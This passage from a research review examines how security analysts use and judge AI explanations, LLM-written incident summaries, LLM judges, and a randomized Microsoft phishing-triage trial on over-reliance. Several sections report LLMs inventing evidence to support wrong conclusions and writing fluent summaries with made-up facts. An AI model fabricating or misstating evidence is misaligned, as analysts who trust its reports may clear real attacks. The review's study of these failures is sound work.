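During triage, the interviewees mostly wanted a short summary of the incident, the indicators of compromise (traces of an attack, such as a known malicious web address) and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions or displays of the model's uncertainty. For the clerk's login, they would presumably prefer "new device, new forwarding rule, disable the account" to a column of scores. They still wanted a brief reason for the alert, and one said seeing a known malicious domain raised their confidence considerably.

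A recommended action isn't really an explanation, though. "Disable the account" gives the analyst nothing to check, and if the verdict is wrong, it only helps them take the wrong action sooner. An interface built entirely around the preference for recommended actions could speed up triage but also increase over-reliance.

The survey respondents had somewhat different preferences, favouring confidence scores, links to known attackers and feature contributions, although many had little or no experience with tools such as SHAP and LIME. Survey respondents can approve of every feature that sounds useful, whereas analysts describing a real shift have to think about what they would look at first. Stated interest also doesn't guarantee use, and in one working SOC, analysts largely ignored an explanation tool.

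An earlier study, *Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022), collected reactions to real SHAP and LIME output by interviewing ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. Each saw an alert from a signature, a rule that fires when traffic matches a known pattern. This signature detected scans in which one machine sends more than 50 connection requests in a second. They also saw an alert from a neural network, shown with no explanation, with LIME and with SHAP. Each method's table listed the three features with the highest scores, and the researchers added a written account of how those features might have influenced the model.

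The interviewees found the signature alert easy to understand, and thought neither kind of alert was faster to analyze than the other. One said the feature tables showed values they would never have thought of checking and that this sped up their work, though nobody timed it. The new insight may not have been sound. The highest-scoring SHAP feature was a value for an IPv6 protocol, while the signature alert concerned TCP traffic between two IPv4 addresses, so the two alerts can't have described the same traffic. A high score also shows only that the model relied on a feature, which may have little to do with attacks.

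Many of the analysts Eriksson and Grov interviewed wanted more than SHAP and LIME provided, although the researchers had expected them to want the details of the model hidden. This seems to contradict what Rastogi and colleagues later heard, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Eriksson and Grov's analysts were discussing a single case, with no queue of alerts waiting. Part of what they wanted was a track record, such as the model's past precision, which an analyst can want without wanting feature scores. And the Tier 3 analysts in Rastogi and colleagues' study did ask for model internals and uncertainty estimates.

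### Knowledge of the organisation

The studies agree most closely that analysts want local context. One manager told Rastogi and colleagues that a confidence percentage would mean more with context about how the system produced it. Another interviewee complained that a popular detection platform lacked the organisation's perspective. Eriksson and Grov's interviewees wanted to know which traffic was internal, what the SOC was supposed to protect, where the sensors were, and what earlier analysts had concluded about the same type of alert.

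A newer interview study, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, gives an example of what goes wrong without this knowledge. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) spoke to 25 SOC staff, seven of them analysts, from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. One manager described an LLM that kept flagging nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Even if an explanation had accurately listed the transfers' size, encryption and timing, the analyst would still have needed the backup schedule.

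These people worked in different organisations and answered different questions, so their agreement is fairly strong evidence of a real need. It also fits Liu and Wang's finding that knowing the organisation removed most of the uncertainty about an incident's grade.

It is harder to say whether more context would improve decisions, because much of what interviewees describe is hypothetical. Thurner and colleagues sensibly labelled each claim as something the person had experienced or only envisioned. One interviewee suggested that an LLM could compare each alert with past ones and recommend actions based on earlier responses, but none of the 25 reported having such a system. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the LLM, but only one had used it.

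### Detail for different tiers

The analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed skipped long explanations when time was short, but wanted more detail when writing reports or doing forensic work. Tier 1 analysts preferred summaries and actions, Tier 2 analysts preferred an account that connected several alerts into one attack, and Tier 3 analysts wanted to see how the model worked. This pattern is plausible because it matches the work each tier does, but the Tier 3 finding is based on only four people.

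In response, the researchers propose a framework called CORTEX, which is unrelated to the triage agents of the same name mentioned earlier. It displays a brief explanation first and adds detail for more senior analysts. For the clerk's login, Tier 1 would see a threat score, a short summary and an immediate action. Tier 2 would also see a timeline of log entries and how important the affected account is. Tier 3 would get feature attributions and details of the model behind the verdict. CORTEX would also record which panels each analyst opens and adjust what it displays by default. This assumes that analysts open the panels they need, but an analyst who trusts the AI too much will open very few, and CORTEX might then show them even less.

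One of the paper's examples of a good explanation also contains mistakes. It describes three log entries as an intruder breaking in by guessing passwords, gaining administrator rights and possibly stealing data. But the entries record a single failed login, which is hardly evidence of repeated guessing. The explanation classifies the sequence as use of the Windows command shell, although the entries come from a Unix-style system. The story reads well, and a busy analyst who had asked for this kind of narrative might not notice the mistakes.

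Junior analysts are probably the most exposed to such errors. One interviewee thought a dashboard with explanations could talk to new staff like a colleague. But some practitioners who spoke to Thurner and colleagues argued that only experts can reliably spot mistakes in an LLM's output. If both are right, junior analysts gain the most from explanations but are the least able to check them.

### The trust-explainability curve

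Rastogi and colleagues also drew a curve of trust against the complexity of an explanation. Trust rises as the explanation gains detail, peaks, and then falls as the detail becomes overwhelming. To produce the curve, the researchers split the interviews into short statements, coded each for the trust it expressed and the level of detail it concerned, converted the codes into scores and averaged them. The curve is therefore not based on analysts' ratings of explanations of different lengths.

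The main text describes trust scores from 1 to 5, but the appendix lists scores out of 10 for 20 remarks by ten analysts. Averaging the listed scores gives these results:

| Level of detail | Remarks | Range of trust scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4–5 | 4.75 |
| Medium | 10 | 6–7 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8–9 | 8.3 |

Trust rises at each step in the published scores, so they don't support a decline. The appendix omits some of the data for lack of space, and a decline may appear in the missing remarks.

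Every remark about high detail also has a higher trust score than every remark about medium detail, and every medium-detail remark scores higher than every low-detail one. This could easily happen if the level of detail influenced the coders when they assigned the scores. The detail levels are doubtful too. Praise for advice on immediate actions counts as high detail for three analysts and as medium detail for three others, and one of the low-detail remarks is a complaint about lacking permission to see deeper explanations. An explanation can plausibly be too long, and interviewees supported this in their own words, but designers can't use the curve to decide when to stop adding detail.

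### Accepting less accurate verdicts

The study's boldest claim is that analysts would accept AI outputs even at lower accuracy, provided the explanations were relevant and backed by evidence. The interview findings include one remark that supports this. An analyst reasoned that extra information with 60% accuracy could still save time almost 60% of the time, and that analysts would work out from experience when it was wrong.

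This is a prediction about how analysts would behave, and nobody tested it by giving them a tool that was right 60% of the time. It also depends on analysts finding out which outputs were wrong, but they often get no feedback on the alerts they close.

A box near the end of the paper describes analysts triaging ten alerts with either basic explanations or CORTEX. Average triage time was 4.1 minutes with basic explanations and 3.3 minutes with CORTEX, about 20% less, and the workload score was 18% lower with CORTEX. But neither the main text nor the appendix gives the number of analysts, how the researchers assigned them to the two interfaces, or how much their times varied. The methods section covers only the survey and the interviews. The box appears among suggestions for how to evaluate explanations, so it may be partly illustrative.

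Even with a proper sample, these measures would not show how many alerts the analysts got right, which is the most important result. The box also reports that analysts' trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time with CORTEX and 64% without it. This match is not trust calibration, because a model can be confident and wrong.

### Why practitioners hold back

People may be more candid when no researcher is asking the questions. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts about LLM tools in security operations, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Nearly all came from one cybersecurity forum, and the researchers couldn't verify the posters' jobs. Most posts were about LLM tools in general, but many of the opinions are relevant to explanations.

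Posters liked LLMs for putting obscure logs into plain language and for adding context to alerts, which is close to what the interviewed analysts asked for. Of the opinions about capabilities, 174 were positive and 97 were negative. Opinions about reliability were mostly negative (55 of 58), and one poster complained that an LLM would invent evidence to support a wrong conclusion. People are more likely to bring up reliability after a tool has failed them, so these counts don't measure what share of practitioners consider LLMs unreliable. They do suggest that fluent explanations had not settled the posters' doubts.

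Several posters also thought checking an LLM's work could use up the time it saved. One said their team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting an LLM workflow as dealing with incidents. Another said an LLM had cut triage from about 45 minutes to under two, although the team still didn't let it take any action. Both could be true of different SOCs, but neither figure is backed by measurements.

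Nath and colleagues found fifty posts that described not using LLM tools. The reasons included disappointing trials (20 posts), a preference for conventional automation (11), company restrictions on public LLMs (10) and opposition to the technology (9). The trials had mostly failed because of poor performance and high costs. Better explanations would do little about most of these objections, so a vendor trying to raise adoption by improving explanations may be working on the wrong problem.

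In almost every interview that Thurner and colleagues conducted, practitioners gave over-reliance on LLMs the highest rating of five risks, although the researchers had chosen and defined the risks. Many interviewees wanted reasoning and sources so that they could verify an LLM's output. But one analyst warned that citations aren't always reliable, and a security engineer who works with LLMs several times a week had observed that an LLM can be persuasive when it is wrong. The engineer's concern is essentially the argument against using analysts' ratings of explanations in place of their decisions.

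### Stated needs and actual decisions

Analysts know best what is missing from their screens, so their repeated requests for local context should influence design even without an experiment. Interviews also give researchers vocabulary for later studies. Eriksson and Grov began by asking what makes a good alert, and heard that it should be actionable and name the type of attack in its title. Few general questionnaires about explanations would include either point. Analysts can also say why they don't use a tool, whereas a record of clicks can show that they ignored it but not that their employer had blocked it.

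Self-report is much weaker evidence about whether explanations improve decisions, because analysts may overstate how careful they are or not know whether their decisions have improved. A few of the people who spoke to Thurner and colleagues admitted that they didn't always verify an LLM's output, and the researchers acknowledge that others may have exaggerated how carefully they checked. When Moosmann and colleagues tested analysts on alerts from their own SOC, the analysts' self-confidence did not reflect how accurately they explained the alerts. An analyst could therefore sincerely report that explanations help them catch the AI's errors while accepting more of those errors than before.

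Thurner and colleagues suggest an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without an LLM, while researchers vary its reasoning, citations and confidence displays. The experiment would directly test several of the interviewees' beliefs.

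## How analysts judge AI-written explanations and summaries

Interviews record what analysts think of explanations in general. To find the faults in a particular text, researchers have to show it to analysts along with the evidence behind it. In the most thorough study of this kind, *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had 18 Google analysts judge and edit summaries of 50 real incidents.

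An incident summary resembles an alert explanation, but analysts write it after the investigation, when the notes already record what happened and how staff responded. They read an explanation while the answer is still unknown, before deciding about the alert. In a summary of the clerk's login, analysts might report to managers and lawyers that an intruder used a stolen password, set up a forwarding rule and lost access when Tier 2 disabled the account. A summary should be easier to write than an explanation of a new alert, although investigation notes also contain early guesses that turned out to be wrong.

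The AI summaries came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model from 2024 much weaker than those available in late 2026. The error rates are therefore out of date, but the kinds of error are still informative.

### 211 comparisons at Google

Kramer and colleagues chose ten incidents from each of five categories: cloud intrusions, coin mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. All dated from 2022 and 2023, so the analysts who wrote the original summaries were unlikely to have used an LLM. Fifteen analysts each reviewed up to 15 incidents. For each incident, they opened the original records, read a human summary and an AI summary in random order, chose the better one and wrote down why. They took a median of 3 minutes 23 seconds per incident.

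The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). The researchers then sorted the written reasons into four groups.

| Quality | AI summary had a problem | AI summary was better |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 73 (35%) | 87 (41%) |
| Factual accuracy | 89 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Concision | 35 (17%) | 23 (11%) |
| Readability | 5 (2%) | 29 (14%) |

Gemini's summaries fell far behind on factual accuracy, but analysts praised their detail more often than they complained about omissions. A developer who saw only the 61% overall preference might think the summaries were somewhat worse all round, and wouldn't know that preventing false statements mattered more than adding information.

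Analysts' preferences also varied by type of incident. They were evenly split on phishing and coin mining, but they preferred the human summary in 79% of malware comparisons and found details missing from 62% of the AI's malware summaries. The instructions to Gemini, which called for two or three sentences without technical words, may partly explain the malware results. It is hard to give a useful account of what a malicious driver did to a Windows machine within those limits.

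These percentages are not ordinary error rates, because each AI summary appeared in about four comparisons and one bad summary could add several complaints. Analysts also volunteered their reasons, so the percentages leave out any faults they didn't mention. When Kramer and colleagues later asked directly about 75 AI drafts, analysts reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 44 of them (59%), so the 42% probably leaves out many small mistakes. The researchers who sorted the comments couldn't see the confidential incident records, so they had to take the analysts' word for what was wrong. One analyst said a human-written summary contained hallucinations, apparently believing that an AI had written it.

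### Errors that read well

The analysts' comments also show that some factual errors can matter far more than others. One AI summary gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware, which is embarrassing but probably harmless. Another implied that security tools had blocked some malware before it ran, when its first stage had run and only the second had failed. A manager who believed that summary might see no reason to examine the machine. Other summaries presented as fact a guess about how a key had leaked, or described a project owner as working to improve security when the records mentioned no such work.

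Omissions vary in the same way. One AI summary of an exposed credential left out that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using it. That finding takes only a short clause to state, but it may be the first thing a lawyer wants to know.

These mistakes don't make a summary harder to read. Analysts complained about the readability of AI summaries five times and about their accuracy 89 times, so someone judging the prose alone would have found almost nothing wrong. The analysts caught the errors because they had the investigation records open and were asked to compare the summaries with them, but an analyst reading a rationale for a new alert has no finished investigation to check it against.

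More recent studies also describe AI output that is well formed but has flawed content. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to assess detection rules written by LLMs. The rules were syntactically correct, but the experts considered them only partly deployable because they were not specific enough and, in 12% of cases, contained faulty logic. Ndichu and colleagues describe a similar gap in LogPrompt, a 2024 system that finds and explains anomalies in logs. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5 for usefulness and readability. Yet on a separate detection test, its F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies a system finds with the share of its warnings that are correct, was at most 0.45 out of 1. These results show that a system can earn high ratings for its explanations while detecting anomalies poorly, but they don't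 prove that fluent text fooled the experts, who may not have seen explanations of the wrong detections.

### Why editors and readers disagreed

In the second part of the Google study, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and produced others by editing an AI draft. They changed a median of 27% of each draft. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 36 of the 75 drafts and harder for 13. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing took 310, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both times included reading about an unfamiliar incident.

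Thirteen of the analysts then said whether working with AI drafts gave them better summaries. Five said yes, five said their summaries were better when they wrote from scratch, and three saw no difference. But two analysts who had taken no part in the earlier experiments mostly preferred the edited AI drafts to the original human summaries. They chose the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the human summary in 17 (11%), and rated the two about equal in the other 17.

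The two groups probably disagreed partly because they were making different comparisons. The editors compared an edited draft with what they could have written that day, while the new judges compared it with a summary written in 2022 or 2023, perhaps at the end of a long shift. The people who produced the AI-assisted summaries also had a list of what a good summary should contain and knew that researchers would read the result, which could improve a summary even without AI.

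The same analysts had also written 67 summaries from scratch under the same instructions, which would have made a fairer comparison, but Kramer and colleagues did not include these in the final judging. The 77% therefore combines the effect of the AI draft with the effect of writing for a study, and nobody can separate the two. Length may also have helped the edited drafts, which had a median of 345 characters, compared with 264 for the original human summaries.

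Editors also know how much work a draft took. One explained that when the AI invented facts, checking and fixing the draft took longer than writing a new one. Readers see only the finished text, so an editor could resent a draft that a reader later admired without either being wrong. Kramer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that editors overestimate how common or serious factual errors are. The study can't settle this because the final judges recorded only preferences, and nobody counted the errors that remained after editing.

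AI drafts might also have a drawback that isn't visible in the text. One analyst valued writing summaries because it made them check that they had answered every question and that the case made sense from end to end. If an AI draft removes that step, the investigation may get worse even as the summary improves.

### Explanations of network packets

Later work tests text that is closer to an alert explanation. *PAIEL*, a study that Kaneko, Okada and colleagues presented in February 2026, used an LLM to explain individual network packets, the small units of data that machines send each other. The packets came from two industrial protocols that few analysts know well, BACnet for building systems and DNP3 for power networks.

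PAIEL reads the operation code in a packet and looks it up in a database built from the protocol's specification. It also searches the specification documents for related passages, condenses what it finds, and passes everything to an LLM, which writes the explanation. The researchers compared the results with explanations from the same LLM (Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model) when it received only the packet. In one example, a packet instructed a device to write the value 12 to a file. The LLM wrote that the data was 12 bytes long when it didn't have the specification, but correctly explained that 12 was the content to be written when it did. The two explanations read equally well, and only someone who knew the protocol would notice the mistake.

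The main human ratings came from one of the researchers, a network expert who rated explanations for 19 private BACnet files containing security alerts. PAIEL's explanations scored higher than the plain LLM's for relevance (3.82 against 3.18 out of 5) but not for accuracy (4.84 against 4.86). Both systems scored close to full marks for accuracy, which left little room to detect an improvement. The ratings are also weak evidence for or against PAIEL because they came from a single rater with a stake in the result.

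For the automatic scores, GPT-4o divided each explanation into statements and calculated the share that the retrieved material supported. Kaneko and colleagues call this share faithfulness, but "support score" is a clearer name because it doesn't measure whether an explanation reflects what produced a verdict. PAIEL's support score was 0.876 on 50 public BACnet files and 0.695 on a public DNP3 file. The plain LLM received no support score because it had no retrieved material.

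Human accuracy ratings and automatic support scores ranked two stripped-down versions of PAIEL in opposite orders. The version with only the database had an accuracy rating of 4.89 and a support score of 0.812 on BACnet, while the version with only the document search had 4.60 and 0.844. This could happen if the search returned a passage about the wrong operation and the LLM repeated it, because GPT-4o would count the statements as supported even though they were wrong about the packet. The two sets of scores come from different files because the researchers couldn't send private traffic to an outside service, so nobody has checked whether the automatic score agrees with the expert's ratings of the same explanations.

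Kaneko and colleagues also had seven SOC analysts compare PAIEL with the plain LLM on packet files from their own work. The analysts rated PAIEL higher on nine of eleven questions. The table shows five of the eleven, including the two on which the plain LLM was rated higher.

| Question | Plain LLM | PAIEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to use the tool | 2.57 | 4.29 |
| Reducing analysis time | 3.86 | 4.43 |
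| Accuracy and reliability | 3.50 | 3.83 |
| Readability | 3.71 | 3.29 |
| Telling normal from abnormal traffic | 3.43 | 3.29 |

The analysts found PAIEL's explanations harder to read but wanted to use them much more, because some felt overwhelmed by the detail but still found it useful. Measuring only readability would have favored the system they wanted to use less. But PAIEL did no better on the question about telling normal from abnormal traffic, which is the closest to triage. With seven analysts, the drop from 3.43 to 3.29 amounts to one point from one person, so it is best read as no difference. The time savings are also the analysts' opinions, since the paper gives no measured times.

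### Language models as judges

Experts' time is scarce, so researchers increasingly use another LLM to rate the text. They give it the text and a set of criteria, and ask for a score and often a reason. How informative the score is depends mostly on what else they give it.

The judge can compare the text with a correct answer if the researchers have one. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, an LLM compared explanations with descriptions of the actual attacks, and average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5 across the tasks. Two of the researchers checked the method by rating 30 of these pairs. The scores cover only activity that the models had correctly flagged, so they leave out persuasive explanations of false alarms.

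*SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for summaries of incident logs, gives its judge a reference account of each incident. The judge scores a report's structure separately from its content, so formatting doesn't affect the marks for diagnosis. It accepts extra details if they are plausible, but treats a missing or contradicted major step as a serious fault. The Google analysts made a similar distinction between embarrassing errors and dangerous ones.

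Without a correct answer, a program can still check a text against evidence. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, describe a system that splits an incident report into individual claims and calculates

support score = supported claims / all claims.

They report that their system raised this score from 0.68 to 0.92 and cut unsupported claims from 0.32 to 0.08. These are the same result, because the two figures add up to 1 both before and after. The system also rewrites any report whose support score falls below a threshold, so a high score is partly built in.

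The formula doesn't penalize omissions, so a report that contained one true sentence and left out the stolen data would score a perfect 1. It also counts a claim as supported if the claim matches the detection system's output, so an accurate report of a wrong detection would score well too. Support scores are useful for catching invented details like those the Google analysts complained about, but they would miss many of the other faults those analysts found.

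### From interviews to an automated score

SOCs rarely have a correct answer to give a judge. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), who all also worked on PAIEL, tried to replace the correct answer with the standards that experienced practitioners apply when they review a report. They built their system, MESSALA, in several steps.

The researchers began by listing the report contents recommended in 13 public guidelines on incident handling. They then interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations for 30 to 60 minutes each. Most of the organisations had no written standard for a good report, but the interviewees applied similar standards. The researchers derived 11 criteria from the interviewees' comments, including a clear conclusion, prioritised next actions, use of local context, and a traceable link from evidence to conclusion. One interviewee complained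 that reports often just listed IP addresses, so the recipient had to investigate again to find out what the machines were for.

The researchers turned the criteria into a checklist of specific questions, such as whether the report compares an event with the device's usual behaviour. GPT-4.1 suggested some of the wording. Three experts reviewed the draft, and an item stayed only if at least two of them found it useful. One of these experts and one researcher then applied the checklist separately to ten real reports. They gave the same answer for just over 60% of the items, and the researchers reworded the items with the most disagreement. Even experienced people often disagree about such questions, so there is no single standard for an automated judge to match.

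MESSALA makes three passes over a report. In the first, an LLM scores each checklist item directly. In the second, an LLM breaks each item into smaller checks. For an item on local context, one check might be whether logs or change records support a claim that the traffic was routine maintenance. In the third, an LLM combines both assessments into a score from 1 to 5 and a written comment.

Okada and colleagues tested the scores on 755 checklist ratings from 50 reports, 40 from real SOCs and 10 from an LLM. Five practitioners supplied the human ratings, with about three scoring each report. But the researchers also state that two of them handled the last 30 reports, so it is unclear how many ratings came from practitioners alone.

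With GPT-4.1 mini, MESSALA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the human scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The correlation was 0.60 with GPT-4o and only 0.38 with the weakest model. But a single simple pass with GPT-4.1 mini already reached 0.65, so MESSALA's extra passes barely improved the ranking. They did correct the simple pass's tendency to score too high, and the typical error fell from 1.24 points to 0.89 on a five-point scale. An error of that size is still large enough to give a mediocre report a good score.

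Agreement can be much closer on narrower questions. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate a break-in, uses detailed checkpoints and three LLM judges from different developers. It reports a correlation of 0.96 between the judges' average and the grades of a security expert, who graded ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The judges were newer models, and agreeing on whether an agent completed a specific step is probably easier than agreeing on whether a report adequately justifies its conclusion. However, only one expert graded the attempts, and another might have graded them differently.

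### What agreement leaves untested

A judge can agree with people on scores but miss faults that they notice. Three veterans compared MESSALA's written comments on 18 reports with the simple judge's. They rated MESSALA's comments much more specific (4.67 against 2.67 out of 5) but slightly less accurate (3.67 against 4.00), partly because the comments gave too much attention to minor issues. An LLM that rated comments on the full set of reports scored MESSALA higher on accuracy as well. The difference in the veterans' accuracy scores is small and comes from only three people, but they also described a weakness in their own words that the LLM's ratings didn't reflect.

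Okada and colleagues also planted defects in 44 good reports, for example by deleting the reasons for a conclusion. MESSALA identified 29 of the defects clearly and 9 partly, while the simple judge identified 16 clearly and 15 partly. The paper's headline detection rate for MESSALA, 86.4%, includes the partial identifications, and without them it is 66%. The result is useful because missing reasons are a common fault, and the simple judge often accepted confident conclusions that lacked them.

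But the paper's example rules for planting defects leave the conclusion unchanged and weaken only the support for it. All 40 real reports also concluded that the alert was benign. The study therefore provides no evidence about how MESSALA would score a report on a real attack, and it never tests a well-argued report with the wrong verdict.

MESSALA also scores the report without access to the logs or investigation records behind it. It can detect when a report gives no evidence for a claim, but it can't check whether the evidence given is real. If a summary described remediation work that never happened and cited a plausible source, MESSALA could not detect the error. The Google analysts could, because they had the records open, and factual errors were their most frequent complaint. A SOC that used such a score to approve AI-written text could therefore approve reports that satisfy every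 item on the checklist but contain factual errors.

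## Controlled experiments on alert decisions

An expert's judgment that a rationale is sound doesn't show how analysts will act on it while working through a queue of alerts. Testing that requires an experiment with known correct answers, some wrong AI verdicts and a comparable group working without the AI. Few security experiments have all three. The best so far is a trial Microsoft ran on its own phishing agent.

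### The Microsoft phishing trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft. The emails were real ones that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders and security researchers examined 93 of them and judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless.

The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. To create a wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the verdict and attached a rationale that suited a harmless message. For example, a malicious email posing as a Microsoft 365 notice received the rationale for a genuine one. Bono also gave some harmless emails wrong "malicious" verdicts, and checked that no detail in a false rationale obviously contradicted its email.

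Each analyst then worked through 25 emails. The agent had labeled five of them "malicious", four correctly, and the other 20 "not malicious", 19 correctly.

Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The Aware group (56) saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open a text file containing its rationale. A notice told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The five flagged emails came first and the 20 cleared ones followed.
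- The Blind group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without verdicts, rationales or any mention of AI.

Everyone could open a folder with a screenshot of the email, its text, its links, pictures of the linked pages, and safe copies of any attachments. They had to label each email "malicious" or "not malicious" and couldn't go back.

### Where the headline gains come from

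According to Bono, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group, and their F1 score was 77% higher. Both figures assume that the software closes every email the agent clears, so that analysts review only the flagged ones. In the experiment, the Aware analysts reviewed all 25 emails. Bono calculated both figures by combining their decisions on flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest, and using the agent's perfect record on the original 93 emails.

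Those assumptions make a large gain almost inevitable. About 12% of the original emails were malicious, so an analyst who opens only the malicious ones finds up to 8.5 times as many per email opened. The gain per minute is smaller because the Aware analysts spent longer on each malicious email. Using the Blind group, Bono attributed 83% of the 6.5-fold gain to skipping the cleared emails and 17% to seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. If the agent makes errors at the rate in the experimental queues and 20% of emails are malicious, the gain drops to about threefold, with the same split.

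Most of the 77% gain in F1 also reflects the agent's accuracy on 93 emails rather than better decisions by people. F1 combines precision, the share of emails called malicious that really are, and recall, the share of malicious emails that analysts find. The Control group averaged 0.42 for precision, 0.79 for recall and 0.53 for F1, while the group with the agent averaged 1.00, 0.88 and 0.93. Precision with the agent had to be perfect, because those analysts never saw a harmless email and so couldn't call one malicious. If recall had stayed at 0.79, perfect precision alone would have raised F1 to about 0.88.

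Bono also calculated results for an agent with 80% precision and recall, which is close to Microsoft's internal measurements. F1 was still 48% higher than in the Control group, but average recall fell from 0.79 to 0.70 because a fifth of the malicious emails would never reach an analyst. Bono then adjusted for experience. First-year analysts had found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, possibly because junior staff handle more reported phishing. The Aware group had the fewest first-year analysts. After the adjustment, the estimated fall in recall was 4 percentage points and no longer statistically significant.

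Bono goes too far in concluding that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. One of the trial's stated questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band of the manual baseline, for example 3 points, and the estimate falls outside that band. A trial this small can't rule out a drop in recall that a SOC would care about.

### Which errors the analysts accepted

The results for the whole queue reveal more about how analysts treat an AI's verdict. The table shows how often each group decided wrongly. The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its column measures how hard the emails were.

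| Agent's verdict | Emails per queue | Wrong decisions, Control | Wrong decisions, Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 4 | 18% | 12% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 19 | 35% | 14% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 1 | 48% | 54% |
| "Not malicious", wrong | 1 | 17% | 46% |

The Aware group missed 46% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the Control group. Each analyst had one such email, so about 26 of the 56 Aware analysts missed theirs, compared with nine of the 52 in the Control group. The Control group missed the other malicious emails about as often (18%), so these emails weren't unusually difficult. The difference is strong evidence that the Aware group over-relied on the agent. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees worried most about this kind of error, in which an over-trusted model wrongly clears an attack, whereas earlier SOC research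 had mostly recorded complaints about false alarms.

The Aware group did much better on harmless emails. Multiplying the rates by the number of emails of each kind gives about 3.2 false alarms per queue in the Aware group and 7.1 in the Control group. The two groups missed nearly the same number of attacks, 0.94 per queue in the Aware group and 0.89 in the Control group, because the Aware analysts did slightly better on correctly flagged emails, though that improvement was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was about 83% with the agent and 68% without it.

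A SOC that tracked only overall accuracy, or even the total number of missed attacks, would therefore have seen no sign of over-reliance. The total looks harmless only because the agent caught four of the five malicious emails. If the agent had wrongly cleared two of the five and analysts had behaved the same way, they would have missed about 1.3 malicious emails per queue with the agent, compared with 0.9 without it.

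Careful analysts using accurate information would still have made some of these extra misses. The notice had told the Aware analysts that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. An analyst who starts from a 5% chance of an attack should want more evidence before calling an email malicious than one who starts from 20%. On the 20 cleared emails, the Aware group avoided about 14 false alarms for each additional attack it missed. Many SOCs would accept that ratio for ordinary spam-like phishing, but probably not for messages aimed at staff who can approve payments.

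Bono concludes that analysts were not prone to "rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts". One piece of evidence is that the Aware group accepted wrong "malicious" verdicts 54% of the time, while the Control group, which saw no verdicts, called the same kind of email malicious 48% of the time. The difference was not significant, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the data are compatible with anything from 13 points fewer errors in the Aware group to 25 points more. Still, nearly half of the Aware analysts overruled a wrong verdict, so they can't all have been accepting verdicts automatically.

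The other evidence is that the Aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group, averaging 2.8 minutes per email against 1.9. It spent less time on harmless emails, averaging 1.8 minutes against 2.4. The paper's table gives these times in seconds, but they must be minutes. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and 20 harmless ones at 1.8 add up to 50, close to the reported total of 50.5, and 50 seconds is too short to triage 25 emails.

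Bono plausibly interprets this as analysts moving their attention to the emails that deserved it. But the Aware group also saw most of its malicious emails at the very start, when people tend to be slow because they are still learning the task, and most of its harmless ones later. Practice alone could produce some of the same pattern. Total queue time did not differ significantly between the groups, so seeing the verdicts and rationales did not clearly save time unless analysts could also skip the cleared emails.

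The narrow claim about malicious verdicts is therefore reasonable but weakly supported. It covers only five of the 25 emails, and the over-reliance appeared among the other 20. Bono acknowledges the over-reliance and treats it as a reason to let the agent close cleared emails by itself, as it does in Microsoft's product, since analysts will mostly agree with it anyway. The trial tested the agent only on emails, but in 2026 Microsoft extended it, in preview, to some cloud and identity alerts, including one for suspicious inbox rules like the one in the clerk's mailbox.

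In the trial, the Aware group took about 36 minutes to review the 20 cleared emails and caught the wrongly cleared one 54% of the time, which works out to about 67 minutes of work per attack found. On the flagged emails, it found an attack roughly every four minutes. A busy SOC might well decide that reviewing cleared emails takes too long. A compromise would be to have analysts check a sample of them without seeing the verdict. The Control group, which worked without verdicts, caught 83% of the wrongly cleared emails, but it also raised many more false alarms.

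### What came bundled with the rationale

Bono designed the trial to evaluate a product, and it shows much less about explanations. The Aware group received the verdict, the rationale and the accuracy notice. The verdict was on the main screen, but the rationale was in a text file among the other evidence, and Bono doesn't report how many analysts opened it. The verdict and the 95% figure, rather than the rationale, may have caused most of the extra misses. A fourth group with the verdict and notice but no rationale would have tested this.

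The planted rationales may also differ from those that accompany real mistakes. A rationale taken from another email has to be fairly generic to fit. When the agent makes its own mistake, its rationale might contain a visible slip that alerts the analyst. It might also be more persuasive because it discusses the actual email, so the real miss rate could be higher or lower than 46%.

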